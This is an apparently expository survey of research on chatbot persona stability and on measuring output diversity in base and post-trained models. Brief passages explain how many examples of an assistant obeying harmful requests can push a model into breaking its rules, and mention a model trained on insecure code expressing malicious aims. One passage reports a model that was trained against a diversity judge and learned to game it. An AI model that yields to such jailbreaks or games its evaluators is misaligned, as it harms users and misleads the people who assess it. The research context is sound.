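Shanahan and colleagues consider a game of twenty questions in which a user tells a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. They argue that the chatbot doesn't commit to an object, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is made of metal, fits in one hand and belongs in a kitchen. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was a spoon. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a tin opener, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

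Regenerating the reply restarts the conversation from the last turn, so anyone with a regenerate button can try it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version for classrooms, in which students see the same history of questions lead to different objects. Shanahan and colleagues did not count how often the object changes, but two later studies turned the game into a formal test.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models choose a secret word, or play a patient with a secret illness, while a program guessed letters or asked about symptoms. Partway through, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation so far. A consistent model would confirm only the secret it revealed in the first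 branch. Chat models that saw only the public conversation failed regardless of size. Some confirmed several candidates, some confirmed only a wrong one, and some denied them all. Giving the model private notes that it could reread on later turns restored consistency.

The same paper offers a proof that no agent limited to the visible conversation can play properly. If two words still fit the conversation, some guess must require a different answer for each. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so its distribution of answers is the same and can't be right for both words. But the proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A model that always chose "apple" could work out every answer from that word and would pass the test without memory. text-davinci-002 showed a weaker form of this consistency, choosing its favourite number up to 70% of the time.

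*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game in which a model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named things. After every turn, the researchers opened a side branch to ask which item the model had chosen, then continued the main conversation without that exchange. They set the temperature to 0 where the interface allowed it, so random draws can't explain most of the changes in the model's answers.

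| Model, without reasoning | Turns with a changed choice, numbers | Turns with a changed choice, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Nearly every conversation contained at least one change. Claude's figure of exactly 100% is odd, since a model picking at random from ten numbers would repeat its last choice about a tenth of the time. Many of the conversations shared their early turns, so they are not independent. Luo and colleagues describe the results as shifts in an internal belief, but the side branches only show what the model would answer if asked at that point.

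Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's character is like the object it is asked to think of in a game of twenty questions, in that the model keeps many possibilities open and the conversation gradually rules some out. They also note that the model could keep to one object if it recorded its choice in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can write such a monologue, but Baldelli and colleagues found that standard chat interfaces discarded it between turns. Where an interface passes earlier reasoning back to the model, regenerating the last reply may well give the same object every time.

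The comparison with characters is limited because chatbot companies work hard to give a model a consistent manner but have little reason to train it to remember a kitchen utensil. A model's character could therefore stay the same across branches, like the player who always chooses an apple. Researchers have to sample the character itself to find out.

### Repeating personality questionnaires

Researchers usually measure a model's persona with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, often covering the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Several recent models give nearly the same answers every time they receive identical input. *PTCBENCH* (2026) ran five independent trials per system and found minimal variation in the default personality, with low to moderate neuroticism throughout.

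*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had each of six models play a patient from a published case and fill in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders, with 50 runs per condition. For five of the models, the standard deviation between runs averaged only 2–4% of the mean score, and for the sixth, GPT OSS, it was 7.7%. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. The scores were stable but overstated how ill the real patients were.

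Samples of this size can miss a rare persona. A character that appears on one branch in twenty would be missing from all five trials 77% of the time, and from all 50 runs 8% of the time. The patient study also supplied the character in the prompt. When the researchers removed it, the models' scores spread over nearly the whole scale, mostly because of differences between models.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about stability. People who took the tests twice gave very consistent answers, while the models' scores varied far more. Small models were the least consistent, and Llama 3.1 8B once answered "C" to a question that offered only A and B. Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Temperature also matters, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated runs at temperature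 0 are almost identical.

A personality score that is stable across repeated samples can still change when the prompt is reworded. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), three equivalent prompts gave one model very different personality scores. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million responses from 25 open models and found that reordering the questions alone could shift the scores considerably. The effect depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave much the same profile in any order, as people do, while the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. A thousand samples with one ordering would therefore give a very precise score for that ordering only.

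*From Prompts to Constructs* gives an example of how these results can coexist. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions, but a prompt assigning the model a different personality could shift them. The paper suggests that researchers may be doing "prompt archaeology", identifying which features of a prompt trigger a regular pattern of answers. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) likewise ask whether tests validated on people measure anything comparable in a model.

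A model's answers about itself can also stay nearly the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with a trait at high, moderate or low intensity through long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-ratings on a repeated questionnaire rose by at most 0.2 points on average. Observers' ratings of how strongly the text expressed the trait fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points for the high-intensity characters, depending on the prompt format.

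### Drift along the Assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for drift in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing. They told three open models to play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a pirate or a ghost, and collected up to 1,200 replies for each. They averaged the activations for each character and did the same for replies in the model's normal manner. The Assistant axis is the difference:

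axis = average for the default assistant − average over the characters

Projecting the activations of any reply onto this axis gives a position, which is high when the model resembles its default assistant.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they moved its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose when their activations were pushed to the extreme.

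To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three models moved well away from it. They conclude in the abstract that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

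Some of this drift may be a direct response to the latest message. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But nearly any message from a therapy conversation shows that it is a therapy conversation, so it also carries information about the earlier turns. The test for attractors could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier turns if a coding question replaced the last message. If the sampled replies returned to the assistant end immediately, the earlier turns would have had little lasting effect.

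The published curves average over conversations, so they don't show whether sibling branches differ. A mean position halfway along the axis could come from a hundred slightly unusual replies or from a mixture of ordinary ones and very strange ones.

The normal position on the axis also depends on the language. Lu and colleagues proposed keeping a model in character by raising any position that falls below a set threshold. On prompts that used a role to elicit harmful behaviour, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on other tasks. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. A reply could therefore look like drift only because it is in a different language from the one researchers used to define the axis.

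In the patient study, questionnaire scores rose in four of the five models tested after nine exchanges of neutral conversation. Separate runs had agreed closely at the start, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the rise.

### Too little variation between requested authors

A model can also fail to change its persona when the user asks it to. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, asked three OpenAI models for 4,374 stories by different kinds of author. The prompts varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, the audience, and the type of story. Hamilton used software to group the stories by shared vocabulary, then read samples.

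The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, reused the same material no matter who the author was supposed to be. Characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred, as did villages, trees and chosen ones. The software mostly found no coherent topic in stories from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. Hamilton concluded that further training had made the models less able to write as different people. Hamilton also believed that nobody had yet reported mode collapse in language models, but janus had done so in 2022.

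The design can't show whether sibling branches differ because it has only one story for each combination of six three-option attributes, two phrasings and three models (3⁶ × 2 × 3 = 4,374). The conclusion also rests on a plot and Hamilton's reading, without a statistical test of how much the requested author mattered. The study is useful as a historical observation because it shows that users don't always want a stable persona.

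### Many characters, one character or an interpretation

Shanahan and colleagues interpret a model as holding many possible characters at once, none of which is its true voice. The best argument for this is that branches can contradict each other about things that would already be settled if there were one character. Regenerated replies in the guessing games contradict each other in this way, and a chatbot can claim a birthplace after a small change to its activations.

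Others think post-training selects one stable character and sampling changes only the wording. The close agreement between repeated questionnaires supports this view. So does a test by Marks and colleagues, which doesn't rely on what a model says about itself and found that the assistant's preferences affect text even where the assistant isn't speaking. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and stopped just before the result. On heads, the user would ask for a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose when given the option, and on tails, a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it generally gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, whereas its base model gave each result about 50%.

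Marks and colleagues at Anthropic take a position between these two. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They describe post-training as a form of Bayesian updating, in which each training example makes characters who would have responded that way more probable and others less so. The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which chance and the conversation narrow further. They state that the Assistant need not be a single, coherent persona in every context.

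This also explains how prompts can get a model to break its rules by first showing it many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Suppose a version of the Assistant that obeys every request starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and is twice as likely as any other version to produce each example. Ten examples raise its probability to about 9%, and twenty raise it to 99%.

Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising effects of training. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. In a comment on a forum copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code made it express malicious aims. If it hadn't, the reader argued, supporters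 could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. A coauthor replied that the insecure code looked deliberate, and that the relevant measure is the increase in malice over the original model. The reader still wanted predictions made in advance.

The objection applies to branches too, because the theory doesn't specify how wide the remaining distribution should be. Ten replies from one character and ten from several would both be compatible with it. Another commenter thought "human-like" was an overstatement for a system that writes a whole file of code without tiring and starts each session with no memory of the last. A third wrote that the theory fits less well for models with extensive character training.

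Another possibility is that the persona exists mainly in the reader's interpretation. Hamilton borrows from literary theory the idea of an "implied author", whom readers infer from a text's style and content and who may differ from the actual writer. A reader who sees a gloomy reply and a cheerful one may infer two characters, or one person on different days. The Assistant axis counts against the strongest version of this view, because changing a model's activations along it changes the identity stated in the model's replies. But the researchers chose the roles that define the axis, and a position on it doesn't determine where one character ends and another begins.

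One user's account shows how much readers must interpret inconsistent replies for themselves. The user had fallen in love with a chatbot character whose regenerated replies were not always consistent with one another. The user reasoned that people would vary in the same way, since copies of a person starting from the same moment would say different things if one heard a loud noise and another sneezed. The user told the character what it had said in a parallel thread, and it replied that this made sense.

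Another forum member objected that branches of a chatbot can differ in far larger ways. If the conversation hasn't mentioned a character's gender, the character may be a man on one branch and a woman on another. The same remark may be a lie on one branch and sincere on another. A sneeze couldn't produce such differences in a person, whose past is already fixed. This is a good answer to the comparison with copies, but it didn't change how the user felt. The user replied that one can still love someone who is confused about their own past, and warned against underestimating how well people explain things away when they have a strong reason to.

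## Measures of output diversity and what each one misses

Two people can disagree about whether the same ten branches are alike because one compares the wording and the other compares the endings or the speakers. Choosing a diversity measure also means choosing what to compare. Some measures need the model's token probabilities, which many interfaces no longer provide, while others need only the finished texts.

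### Measures that use token probabilities

Next-token entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the whole vocabulary, describes only the next position after a particular text. If an API returns only the twenty most likely tokens, an observer can bound the entropy but not calculate it exactly.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend the idea to whole replies. If H is the entropy of the distribution over complete replies, exp(H) is the effective number of replies, meaning how many equally likely replies would have the same entropy. They imagine these replies as the leaves of a tree that is N tokens deep and splits into B branches at every token. Such a tree has B^N leaves, so

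B = exp(H / N)

Differences in the branching factor compound with each token. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives 12¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, effective paths, while a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 6. Yang and colleagues report values of about 12 near the start of replies from some base models and about 1.2 for their post-trained versions.

There are too many possible replies to compute the entropy over all of them, so one method estimates it from 50 replies per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short replies, it averages the entropy across token positions. For long ones, it saves memory by using the reply's negative log-probability divided by its length, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. It then averages the 50 results and takes the exponential. The estimate misses the least likely tokens because top-p sampling excludes them.

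Small samples tend to give low entropy estimates. In one check by Yang and colleagues, the estimate rose steadily as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64, and they advise reading absolute values as lower bounds. For replies of a fixed length, the estimate is correct on average over many batches, so the low values come mostly from skew. Most small batches miss the rare reply that drifts into unpredictable text, and the few that include one give estimates that are too high.

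The branching factor also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. A reply distribution with a total entropy of 10 nats has a branching factor of 1.65 if the replies are 20 tokens long, but 2.72 if another model's tokenizer splits the same replies into 10 longer tokens. The paper states that longer tokens lower the branching factor, but under its formula they raise it. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version avoids the problem because the two share a vocabulary.

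An average also doesn't show where the outputs branch. Suppose one model samples from two equally likely tokens at each of two positions, while another samples from four equally likely tokens at the first position and has only one possible token at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but the first token determines the whole output only in the second model.

### Measures that need only the texts

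An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The usual measure of varied wording is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2, the proportion of different sequences, is 0.75. Longer texts tend to score lower because common phrases recur, so branches should be cut to the same length before comparison.

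The measure does not account for meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of someone asking what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" share no phrases but give the same answer.

Embeddings are meant to capture meaning. The average embedding similarity of n texts is

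S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of text i and the sum covers every pair. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used 50 replies per question, which makes 1,225 pairs, and an embedding model from OpenAI. Replies paired at random across all their questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. This is a guide to the scale and not a fair baseline, as they point out, because two quite different answers to the same question still share a topic.

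The average dissimilarity between pairs of texts becomes less sensitive to added variety as variety grows. If the texts fall into m equally large groups, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the average is about 1 − 1/m. It rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when two groups become four, but only from 0.88 to 0.94 when eight become sixteen.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure without this flaw. The user puts the similarity of every pair into an n × n table, divides each entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

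VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

In the example with groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares, so the score equals m, the number of groups. The user can choose almost any similarity function, so the same formula can measure variety of wording, topic or ending.

The Vendi score is harder to interpret when texts are partly similar, because it then also depends on the number of texts. If every pair among ten texts has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.4. For fifty texts with the same pairwise similarity, it is 3.5. Scores should therefore be compared only between batches of the same size.

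### Clusters and known sets of answers

A more direct method is to sort the texts into clusters, count the clusters, and calculate the entropy of their shares:

H_outcome = −Σ q_c ln q_c

Here q_c is the share of texts in cluster c. If the clusters are endings or answers, this is the entropy of the outcome distribution. If they are meanings, it is called semantic entropy, which researchers use to detect answers that a model has made up. Both measures depend on a judgment about when two texts belong in the same cluster.

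Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, gave this job to GPT-5.2, which sorted correct solutions to a maths problem by their approach. They then calculated cov@N, the expected number of different approaches among N solutions. For independent samples from known shares, this is

cov@N = Σ (1 − (1 − q_c)^N)

For the character who may leave home, the three kinds of advice have shares of 70, 20 and 10%, and a batch of ten replies contains 2.5 of them on average. The true outcome entropy is 0.80, but the entropy calculated from batches of ten averages 0.69, because the rarer kinds are often missing.

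For some tasks the full set of valid answers, V, is known. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, then define two quantities:

validity = total probability of the answers in V

diversity = exp(entropy among the valid answers) / |V|

Janus's random-number prompt has 101 valid answers, so diversity here is the effective number of answers divided by 101. If the most likely answer has a probability of 10%, the effective number is 87 and the diversity is 0.86. If its probability is 70%, they fall to 7 and 0.07.

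Diversity losses multiply with length. A model that effectively uses eight of the ten digits at each position has a diversity of 0.8 for one digit and 0.41 for a string of four. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measure coverage more simply, as the fraction of valid answers that a truncation rule leaves reachable. This measure counts an answer with a probability of one in a million as much as the most likely one. Both measures require a list of all valid answers, which is possible for digits or the names of US states but not for stories. The entropy version also assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable, which is true for random digits but for few other tasks.

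### Two cases where the measures disagree

Gwern objects that token entropy can miss what stories have in common. If ten stories have different characters, plots and wording but all end at a wedding, token entropy is high throughout even though the entropy of the endings is zero.

Suppose a model writes 50-token answers that are identical except for the first word, which is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The total entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the branching factor is exp(0.69 / 50), or about 1.01. By that measure the answers barely vary, but their outcome entropy is also 0.69 nats (one bit), the maximum for a yes/no question.

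The table gives scores for ten texts of each kind, and the yes-or-no answers are five "yes" and five "no". The first three figures for the stories are invented, as is the similarity of 0.95 between a "yes" and a "no" answer.

| Measure | Ten wedding stories | Ten yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 5 | 1.01 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Average embedding similarity | 0.6 | 0.97 |
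| Vendi score from embeddings | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Entropy of endings or answers | 0 | 0.69 |
| Vendi score from endings or answers | 1 | 2 |

The stories score as far more diverse than the yes/no answers on the first four measures, but less diverse on the last two. The two Vendi scores differ only in their similarity function. Someone who saw only the first four figures for the yes/no answers could easily conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

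Yang and colleagues describe another pair of cases. In one, a model chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and continues almost identically after either, so the branching factor for that step is 2 even though the samples are alike. In the other, one token has a probability of 0.99, and the alternative leads to a very different text. The branching factor is only 1.06, but Yang and colleagues describe the samples as highly diverse. That seems too strong, because only 2% of pairs would contain one text of each kind, and ten samples would all be the same 90% of the time. The rare branch would also barely change an average over pairs.

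### Which measure tests which observation

**Sameness of wording** is the easiest observation to test. It can be measured by counting distinct n-grams or with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each text's phrasing overlaps with the others. If probabilities are available, the branching factor is a better measure because it also indicates whether further samples would be just as alike. The coloured tokens in janus's screenshots showed the same information informally.

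The entropy of the outcome distribution measures **sameness of ending**. The outcome categories should be written down before anyone reads the branches. To find where an ending became fixed, an observer can compare the outcome distributions before and after a given point, as Macar and colleagues do with KL divergence.

Jumps in token entropy can help identify where to branch. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) took one solution to each problem in a maths benchmark and restarted it 16 times from each of ten positions. Five were among the positions where entropy had risen most from one token to the next, and five were among those where it had risen least. Restarts after large jumps led to more varied conclusions.

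**Return after a change**, the test for an attractor, has no standard measure. The obvious candidate is the share of edited branches that return to the recurring content, but researchers would have to agree on how much to edit and how long to wait for a return.

The closest published measure is the resilience score from Macar and colleagues, which counts the rounds of resampling needed to keep a removed idea out of a model's reasoning. It tests removal, whereas janus added text that led away from the usual ending. It also relies on an embedding to determine similarity. Bogdan and colleagues describe overdetermination, where the preceding text at some points constrains the next sentence so much that most replacements resemble the original. A high score at those points may reflect only the preceding text, which resampling leaves in place.

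**Change of speaker** has no standard measure either. A person or another model can label the speaker on each branch, and the entropy of the labels measures the variation. This works well when one diarist is a nurse and another is a retired sailor, but less well when the speakers are a cheerful assistant and a gloomy one, because the result then depends on how finely the labels divide moods.

Embeddings may not help measure differences in character, because most of them place texts with the same meaning close together, whoever is speaking. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) also tried an embedding trained to represent style in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found, as they expected, that it could not measure diversity of meaning. A style embedding might separate a pirate from a lawyer, but it could miss the difference between a reply that mentions having had a childhood and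 one that denies it, because both could be written in the same style. Positions on the Assistant axis come closer to measuring character, but they require access to the model's activations.

### Why diversity has to be read with quality

Nonsense scores well on most of these measures. A model that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a branching factor of 50,000, and its texts would share almost no phrases. Raising the temperature until the text becomes incoherent moves any model in that direction. A diversity score alone therefore can't distinguish a model with many good answers from one with a single good answer and many nonsensical ones.

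One remedy is to remove bad texts before measuring diversity. Lee and colleagues count approaches only among correct solutions, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculate diversity only among valid answers and report validity alongside it. Friedman and Dieng recommend using a separate quality measure with the Vendi score. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) instead builds a quality rating for each item into the score. The combined score is convenient for choosing which experiment to run next, but less useful for describing a model, because a reader can't tell whether a low value means the texts are similar or bad.

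When a question has only one correct answer, diversity is a fault, because at least one of any two different answers must be wrong. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) included such questions in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* and sampled five replies to each. Higher temperatures and general requests for diverse replies produced an average of about two different answers per question.

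The apparent trade-off between diversity and quality also depends on how researchers measure both. When Jain and colleagues measured diversity by differences in vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's more diverse replies scored clearly lower in quality. They then measured diversity in what matters for each task, such as plot in a story or viewpoint in advice, and graded quality with a checklist for each prompt. The trade-off nearly disappeared, though it remained more noticeable for open-weight models. Part of the original gap in quality came from the reward model applying one standard to every kind of request.

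### Agreement with human judgement

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures without human raters. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on real sentences. On real sentences, the Vendi score reached a correlation of 0.77, and the best measure, which uses a graph built from the embeddings, reached 0.88. No measure was best at everything, and some results changed with the embedding model. The sets consisted of single sentences and were far larger than any tree a Loom user would grow.

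Tevet and Berant asked people to write sets of replies with either diverse or similar content, varying the words in both cases. Human raters distinguished the two kinds of set much better than any automatic measure did. Measures based on n-grams did poorly, although they had tracked changes in temperature well. A measure can therefore look reliable if researchers test it only by raising the temperature.

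The embedding models in that study are now old, and newer results are better. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two GPT-4o replies in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, then compared the majority judgment with several measures.

| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (how little the texts shrink together) | 0.28 | 0.19 |
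| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Language-model judges told what matters for the task | 0.90–0.94 | 0.67–0.87 |

For creative writing, embedding distance did about as well as the judges. But each task had only 15 pairs, so the differences in that column mean little.

The simpler measures work much less well on mathematics. Lee and colleagues had people judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Solutions to a typical problem shared about 61% of their words, mostly in restated conditions and routine steps, which hid differences in method. Light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, usually made two solutions with the same approach score as further apart than two with different approaches. Existing measures could generally distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing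 two from three.

Lee and colleagues found that their GPT-5.2 judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, slightly above the 80% on which the two annotators agreed with each other. Nearly all of that agreement came from the easy cases, the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed, where the judge differed from them on only 2. It must have differed from the human label on 10 of the other 16 pairs, which the researchers had to settle themselves. When they trained a model to earn a high diversity score from such a judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

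People also disagree about diversity more than about some other qualities. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three annotators compared sets of five texts. Their agreement was 0.72 for creativity and 0.42 for diversity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the disagreement about diversity to some annotators giving more weight to wording and others to structure or meaning. Five annotators in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reached a similar 0.45 for diversity.

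Tevet and Berant noticed two more problems with human ratings in a pilot with graduate students. Raters gave a set a lower diversity score when its texts were of poor quality, so the researchers asked later raters to assess quality first and then ignore it when judging diversity. Raters also struggled with more than ten texts at once, and a Loom tree with five branches at every node exceeds that number after two levels, when it has 25 texts.

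## Measured diversity in base and post-trained models

In most controlled comparisons, post-trained models produce less diverse outputs than the base models they came from. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, and researchers disagree about which part of the training causes it.

### Branching factor before and after post-training

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on exam questions, news writing, stories, texts with forbidden words, and prompts made of random characters. The post-trained versions had a branching factor two to five times lower over a whole reply, and ten times lower at the start of some replies. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

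The branching factor also fell as the reply went on, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote. The fall therefore occurs even without post-training or a meaningful opening, and seems to come from the model conditioning on more and more of its own output. Loom users who drew most of their branches near the root of a tree were therefore sampling where the branching factor was highest.

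Yang and colleagues also warn against branching late, because accuracy dropped sharply when they restarted exam answers at the 25th or 200th token. The procedure they describe should not cause this drop. If a program keeps the first 200 tokens of a randomly sampled reply and samples the rest from the same distribution, the result is another random reply, with the same average accuracy. The drop must come from some other difference, such as different sampling settings or the choice of which replies to restart.

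Yang and colleagues also tested whether post-training creates a narrow distribution or only steers the model into one it already had. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but wherever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers infer that the base model already has narrow continuations for openings such as "Sure", and that post-training mainly teaches it to open that way. The result fits this idea, but the design favours it because the program replaced the words the base model was least certain of. A cleaner test would give the base model a fixed opening and let it write the rest without replacements.

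Sampling settings also have less effect when the branching factor is low. On science exam questions, Llama-3-70B lost 19% of its accuracy when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed top-p truncation, while its instruction-tuned version lost 3%. Instruction tuning protects small models less. Llama-3.1-8B lost 31% of its accuracy, and its instruction-tuned version lost 20%.

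### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks where predictability is a handicap. They compared the Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and the third added reinforcement learning as well. The fourth version was Meta's instruction-tuned model.

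Each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. All the post-trained models chose 7 most often. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, or further. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

When asked for ten numbers in one reply, the post-trained models covered the range more evenly, but did so by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which fair random draws would produce about once in 650 attempts. The base model's most common result was three repeats, the same as for fair random draws.

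In the games, each model played against a program that read its move probabilities and countered the most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player (70 billion parameters) | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised only | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34 | −30 |
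| Tülu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | −50 | −38 |

West and Potts also ran small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems each from the base model and two post-trained ones. In all four contests, raters judged a base model poem the most original, but they never judged one the most pleasant. Raters' overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Raters may therefore reward pleasantness more than originality, though four contests are a small sample.

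### How alike the answers of current models are

Companies seldom release the base versions of their newest models, so outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on them. Studies of current models instead compare them with one another or with people.

Jiang and colleagues found that, across 100 open-ended questions, the average similarity among a model's 50 replies to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 replies fell into two main groups, a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

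*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues that weakens this evidence. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of different answers still crossed the similarity threshold, although some of the effect remained. Parikh avoids embeddings by asking for single words, which either match or don't. Parikh sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually eight times each.

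In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" was 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" was 95% for tools. For "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit did not cause this concentration, since "oak" still came first in 95% of replies without it.

People's answers vary more than models' answers. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded which example people gave first, and the top answer's share averaged 36% among people and 69% among models. Only 31% of people named oak first when listing trees. The comparison is approximate because the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. When Parikh gave each model a single vote, as each person had, the effective number of answers in the 14 categories with full data for people was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

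Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are compared with the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.30 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, while several fifth-generation Claude models became less so. Reasoning also made answers more conventional. Among 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, the average score was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with the default settings.

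A model's answer can differ from other models' answers without varying between runs. Claude Fable 5 gave gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models gave cheddar. This raises its score in the census, but comparing its branches would show no variety.

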